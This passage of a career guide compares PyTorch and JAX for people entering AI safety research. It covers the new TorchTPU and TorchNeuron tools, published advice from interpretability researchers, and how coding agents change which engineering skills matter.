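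A lab with three kinds of chip can't rely on CUDA alone, but its chips don't determine which framework its researchers use. In September 2025 Anthropic traced some faulty Claude responses to a bug in XLA's compiler for TPUs, so at least some of its TPU code passes through XLA. That code is usually written in JAX, though PyTorch can use XLA too. Anthropic's interpretability job posting accepts either PyTorch on GPUs or JAX on TPUs, which is consistent with the company using both. For someone applying there, being willing to learn the second framework is therefore more useful than guessing correctly which to learn first.

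### PyTorch on TPUs and Trainium

For years, TPUs were a practical reason to learn JAX, because anyone who wanted to use them well needed it. Google had offered a way to run PyTorch on TPUs since 2020, called PyTorch/XLA, but it was awkward. It collected operations and compiled them together. *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026), by the team that built PyTorch/XLA's replacement, recounts that users had to mark in their code what to compile, then wait a long time for the compiler, and that they had no proper eager mode.

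Google began work on the replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 and released it as open source on 20 October 2026. TorchTPU makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device, so a script only needs `model.to("cuda")` changed to `model.to("tpu")`. PyTorch then runs the TPU version of each operation. The TorchTPU team reports that it supports about 450 operations and that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face run without further changes. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use TorchTPU in production.

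TorchTPU users can choose how much speed to trade for ease of inspection. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *TorchTPU*, describe three eager modes:

- Debug Eager waits for each operation to finish before starting the next, which is slow but shows exactly where a run fails.
- Strict Eager also sends operations one at a time but doesn't wait for them, as PyTorch normally works on a GPU.
- Fused Eager combines neighbouring operations into larger pieces as the program runs, and is 50% to more than 100% faster than Strict Eager.

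For the highest speed, `torch.compile` records the whole model and passes it to XLA, as JAX does. TorchTPU doesn't need JAX, but engineers can write custom low-level routines in JAX and call them from PyTorch.

The shared compiler brings some of JAX's restrictions, so a new input length can trigger another compilation. If three prompts have 37, 52 and 64 tokens, the compiler may run three times; padding them all to 64 reduces that to one. The Cambrian research group's *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* warns that each recompilation can take minutes, and that a run whose shapes change at every step could spend 99% of its time compiling. Basile and colleagues named reducing these recompilations as a main goal for 2026, and the TorchTPU team still lists it among the project's aims.

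Code written for GPUs may also run poorly on TPUs. For example, many models split attention into heads of 64 dimensions, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at 128 or 256. The TorchTPU team's conference slides, *TorchTPU* (2026), also warn against operations whose output size depends on the data, which also fail under `jax.jit`. Until the team finishes its own performance guide, the slides refer PyTorch users to an online book about scaling models with JAX. PyTorch users can now avoid JAX's syntax on TPUs, but they still need to learn much of what JAX users learn to get good performance.

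Amazon released a similar tool for Trainium, TorchNeuron, on the same day. Bshara, Hundt and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, give the code change as `.to('neuron')`, and users can again choose between eager execution and `torch.compile`. Corvoysier (2026), in *Does Your Model Run on AWS Trainium?*, reports that Hugging Face's model code now runs on the chip and introduces a page that lists which popular models work unmodified.

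TorchNeuron is in public beta and supports only Trainium2 and Trainium3, according to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*. In eager mode, an operation with no Trainium version runs on the CPU with a warning, so the model still works but may slow down. Under `torch.compile`, an unsupported operation normally stops compilation.

TorchNeuron has an optional mode that merges operations for speed, but printing an activation can prevent a merge because the value has to exist before it can be printed. Interpretability work that reads activations can therefore run slower, even where the code looks like ordinary PyTorch. Chen and Patel tried Trainium3 for about two weeks and liked it, but they hit a couple of bugs and judged the software far less mature than CUDA.

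TorchTPU matters most to people outside Google, who can now rent TPUs without learning JAX first. Google DeepMind has much less reason to switch to PyTorch, because Google already trains and serves Gemini on TPUs and does most of its new model development in JAX. Google presents TorchTPU as a way to attract customers who write PyTorch, and has not mentioned any plan to move Gemini to PyTorch in its announcements. Someone who joins Google DeepMind to work on Gemini's safety should still expect to read and write JAX.

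## What researchers and career guides advise

Most published advice for people entering safety research recommends PyTorch. Some of it allows for either framework, and almost none recommends starting with JAX. The advice comes from only a handful of people, mostly in interpretability, and several wrote before coding agents were very useful, so their reasons are more informative than a count of their recommendations.

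### Advice from people who hire or supervise

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and supervises newcomers through the MATS fellowship. In an early guide to the field, he told readers to try "PyTorch over other frameworks (Jax, Tensorflow, etc)". He gave no reason in that line, but the guide's exercises rely on TransformerLens, his own PyTorch library.

Nanda said readers could move on from PyTorch once they had trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith set an even easier goal, fitting a linear regression on a GPU in Google's Colab notebooks, and told readers not to overdo it.

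Nanda and Smith's main warning was about rearranging and multiplying tensors. Multiplying by a 768 × 768 weight matrix the wrong way round, for example, gives wrong numbers but no error, because the sizes still match. They recommend `einsum`, which makes the programmer label every dimension. In `torch.einsum("bsh,hd->bsd", x, W)`, the repeated `h` marks the dimension to sum over. JAX's `einsum` takes the same string, so this habit carries over.

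In September 2025 Nanda published a new guide that lists practical PyTorch as essential. He recommends spending at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on all the basics. He advises readers to use that time to code a transformer from scratch, learn the main interpretability techniques and get comfortable with one library, TransformerLens or nnsight. He suggests asking language models to fill any gaps in their knowledge, including PyTorch basics. He then recommends starting research projects of one to five days, whether or not readers feel ready, because he thinks people learn the rest faster by running experiments.

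Nanda recommends PyTorch even though he works at DeepMind, which uses JAX. His early guide may predate the job, since AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced him as an independent researcher about to join DeepMind. But he wrote the 2025 guide while leading a team there. The advice makes sense because his readers are outside Google, where they study open models with public tools, and he considers good public research their best credential. His colleagues also supervise this kind of work. Rohin Shah wrote in early 2025 that about ten members of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team had mentored some 50 outside researchers over the previous year, producing around 25 papers.

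Nanda also warns that his curriculum doesn't fully prepare people for a lab job. Most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills, because hundreds of researchers share one large codebase. Weak engineering is among the most common reasons his team rejects otherwise promising researchers. He says he has no great advice on fixing this beyond working in bigger codebases and programming alongside more experienced people.

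In 2025, a Google DeepMind team recruited for a group that would use interpretability to make deployed models safer. It said that Arthur Conmy, who was to run the group, had already had to solve awkward infrastructure problems, because Google had heavily optimised the code that serves its models and this made their activations hard to reach. Outsiders can't practise on that code, whichever framework they learn. The team's ideal candidate had experience in machine-learning engineering and some hands-on interpretability research.

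Advice from Anthropic was just as neutral about frameworks. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Andy Jones, then an engineer there, encouraged people to apply to safety groups if they could write a pull request (a proposed code change) for a major machine-learning library, but he didn't specify which one. He also wrote that Anthropic's engineers often had experience with distributed or numerical systems, which people can gain with either framework. Coding agents can now write many pull requests, so Jones's test reveals less about an applicant than it did in 2021.

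### Advice from people who summarise others

Gabriel Mukobi's 2022 guide for aspiring safety research engineers accepts either framework. It has seven levels:

1. AI safety fundamentals
2. Software engineering
3. Machine learning
4. Deep learning
5. Transformers
6. Reimplementing papers
7. Original experiments

At level 3 of Mukobi's guide, readers code simple models "in a library like PyTorch or JAX", and at level 5 they write a transformer from scratch in either. Mukobi estimated that each of the seven levels would take at least 100–200 hours, or 700–1,400 in total, which is 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week.

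This looks much slower than Nanda's month, but Nanda assumes readers already know Python and introductory machine learning. His month roughly matches Mukobi's levels 4 and 5, which take 200–400 hours. They disagree more about when to start research. Mukobi leaves original experiments until last, while Nanda wants people to do small ones after 200 hours.

Mukobi wasn't yet a research engineer and said he had mostly distilled other people's advice. His best evidence was his conversations with staff at most of the organisations then doing experimental safety research, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research. All of them said reading a recent paper and implementing it efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate. In a comment on the guide, someone who hires engineers said safety knowledge is easier to pick up on the job than coding and machine-learning skills. Both points are reasons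 to get good at one framework rather than learn a little of two.

A more recent guide, from late 2025 or after, more firmly advises aspiring research engineers to get good at deep learning in PyTorch. Its author teaches for BlueDot, an AI safety course provider. The guide also calls TransformerLens essential for interpretability, recommends the free PyTorch course ARENA, and suggests allowing about a year for learning and job hunting together.

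These guides agree partly because they draw on the same material. Nanda recommends ARENA, whose interpretability exercises use TransformerLens. A reader of all three guides will see PyTorch recommended several times, but much of that advice traces back to one group of researchers and their tools.

### The case for learning JAX first

No research engineer on a safety team seems to have argued publicly for learning JAX first. The fullest defence of JAX is *PyTorch is dead. Long live JAX*, a blog post from about August 2024 by neel04 (not Neel Nanda). It is aimed at machine-learning researchers in general, and neel04 admits to not being a software engineer. The post argues that JAX is the better tool, which doesn't necessarily make it the better one to learn first.

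The best reason to start with JAX is wanting to work only on Gemini's safety, since that job involves reading JAX code. Even then, learning PyTorch first adds little time, because most of what a PyTorch user knows carries over to JAX. Most applicants also need research to show, and they can produce it sooner with PyTorch's tools. Starting with JAX makes more sense for an experienced engineer who already has a strong record and wants to build training systems.

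neel04 mainly argues that JAX is better suited to large-scale training. PyTorch's developers designed it for flexible experiments and added tools for huge models later, and those tools didn't always work together. For months, PyTorch's method for splitting a model across GPUs failed when used with `torch.compile`. JAX leaves most of the work of splitting a model to its compiler.

That is a real advantage for people who train large models, but few beginners do. In his early guide, Nanda calls models too big for one GPU a massive pain, and in his newer one he warns against projects that need a lot of computing power. A commenter on the newer guide pointed out that industry employers value experience training on several GPUs. This is a good reason to learn distributed training eventually, which people can also do in PyTorch.

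neel04 also argues that pure functions prevent mistakes, because researchers can check each part of a program separately. neel04 once set PyTorch's random seeds in the wrong file, where they had no effect, and had to throw out all the experiments. JAX's explicit random keys would have prevented this.

Learning to write pure functions is worthwhile, but a PyTorch user can practise with `torch.func` and still have hooks for a first interpretability experiment.

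Google's free teaching material makes JAX easier to learn, but much of it is for people who already know PyTorch. Siddiqui's tutorial, for example, explains JAX through PyTorch's components, so a complete beginner would get less out of it. Google has also given researchers free TPU time through its TPU Research Cloud. This was a stronger reason to learn JAX before TorchTPU let people use the same chips from PyTorch.

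JAX beginners also have to choose a neural-network library, and experienced users disagree about which. Siddiqui favours Flax's NNX, but neel04 calls Flax "absolutely hell for beginners transitioning from PyTorch", considers NNX a waste of time, and recommends Equinox instead. PyTorch includes its own neural-network library, so a beginner can put off that choice.

### Whether framework skill still matters

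Some people think the choice of framework matters less now that AI writes so much of the code. A career guide from around 2024 predicts that machine-learning engineering skills will lose value as AI gets better at programming. It describes a friend who hadn't studied computer science but got into MATS in 2023 because of their good ideas about AI risk. The friend had GPT-4 write most of the code for their experiments and did very well. This is only one person, but GPT-4 was far weaker than the agents available now.

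Willison (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, an experienced machine-learning researcher who uses Claude Code to find out whether a research question is worth pursuing. He can now get a first answer with a few days of GPU time and without taking up anyone else's time. He can also judge whether that answer makes sense, which a beginner may not be able to do.

Coding agents could also change which people safety organisations want. In *FAQ*, Shah (2021) distinguishes research leads, who set the agenda, from research helpers, who carry out the leads' projects and need less research experience. MATS similarly distinguishes Connectors, who define new agendas, from Iterators, who develop them through experiments. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS says that Iterators have historically been in the highest demand. This is starting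 to change, partly because coding agents make it easier to do research without being a strong engineer. If that continues, helpers and Iterators will gain less from writing PyTorch or JAX quickly and more from choosing good experiments.

Elicit had the same problem testing engineers. It wrote a new take-home task, and then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which solved it almost at once. Elicit now thinks interviews should test prioritisation, taste and communication, and it has considered directly testing how well candidates review AI-written code.

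Nanda agrees that AI is changing engineering, but he expects deeper skills to be much harder to automate than shallow ones. By this standard, writing a PyTorch training loop from memory is a shallow skill, and finding a subtle fault in a large research codebase is a deep one. His guide urges people to use language models heavily for research code, but to try writing the code themselves first when learning a new library, with the model as a tutor. He also recommends rewriting key experiments by hand before publication if AI wrote most of the original code.

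In one of Nanda's exercises, readers make a happiness steering vector for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, from its average activations on 32 happy and 32 sad prompts. Nanda warns them to leave out the first token of each prompt, because its activations are often unusually large.

Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 in one direction and every other token has 0. If the happy prompts are 10 tokens long, their average in that direction is 100. If the sad prompts are 20 tokens long, their average is 50. The steering vector then contains a difference of 50 that comes entirely from prompt length. The code runs without an error, and adding the vector may well change what the model writes, so someone could mistake this for a real result.

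To fix it, the researcher changes `acts.mean(0)` to `acts[1:].mean(0)`, where `acts` holds one prompt's activations, one row per token. The line is identical in PyTorch and JAX. An agent can make the change in seconds, but the researcher has to know that the first token is a problem, or at least suspect it enough to check. They also need to read the code well enough to see whether the agent included that token in the mean.

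Nanda's advice on specific AI tools has become outdated faster. In September 2025 he thought Claude Code was bad for learning and preferred an editor that made it easier to read the AI's code. Agents have improved a lot since then, and Farquhar and Shah now look for people who work well with them. Rewriting every key experiment by hand may now be too slow for some projects. A researcher could instead test the agent's code on a tiny example with a known answer, such as the steering calculation above. This test takes a few minutes in either framework.
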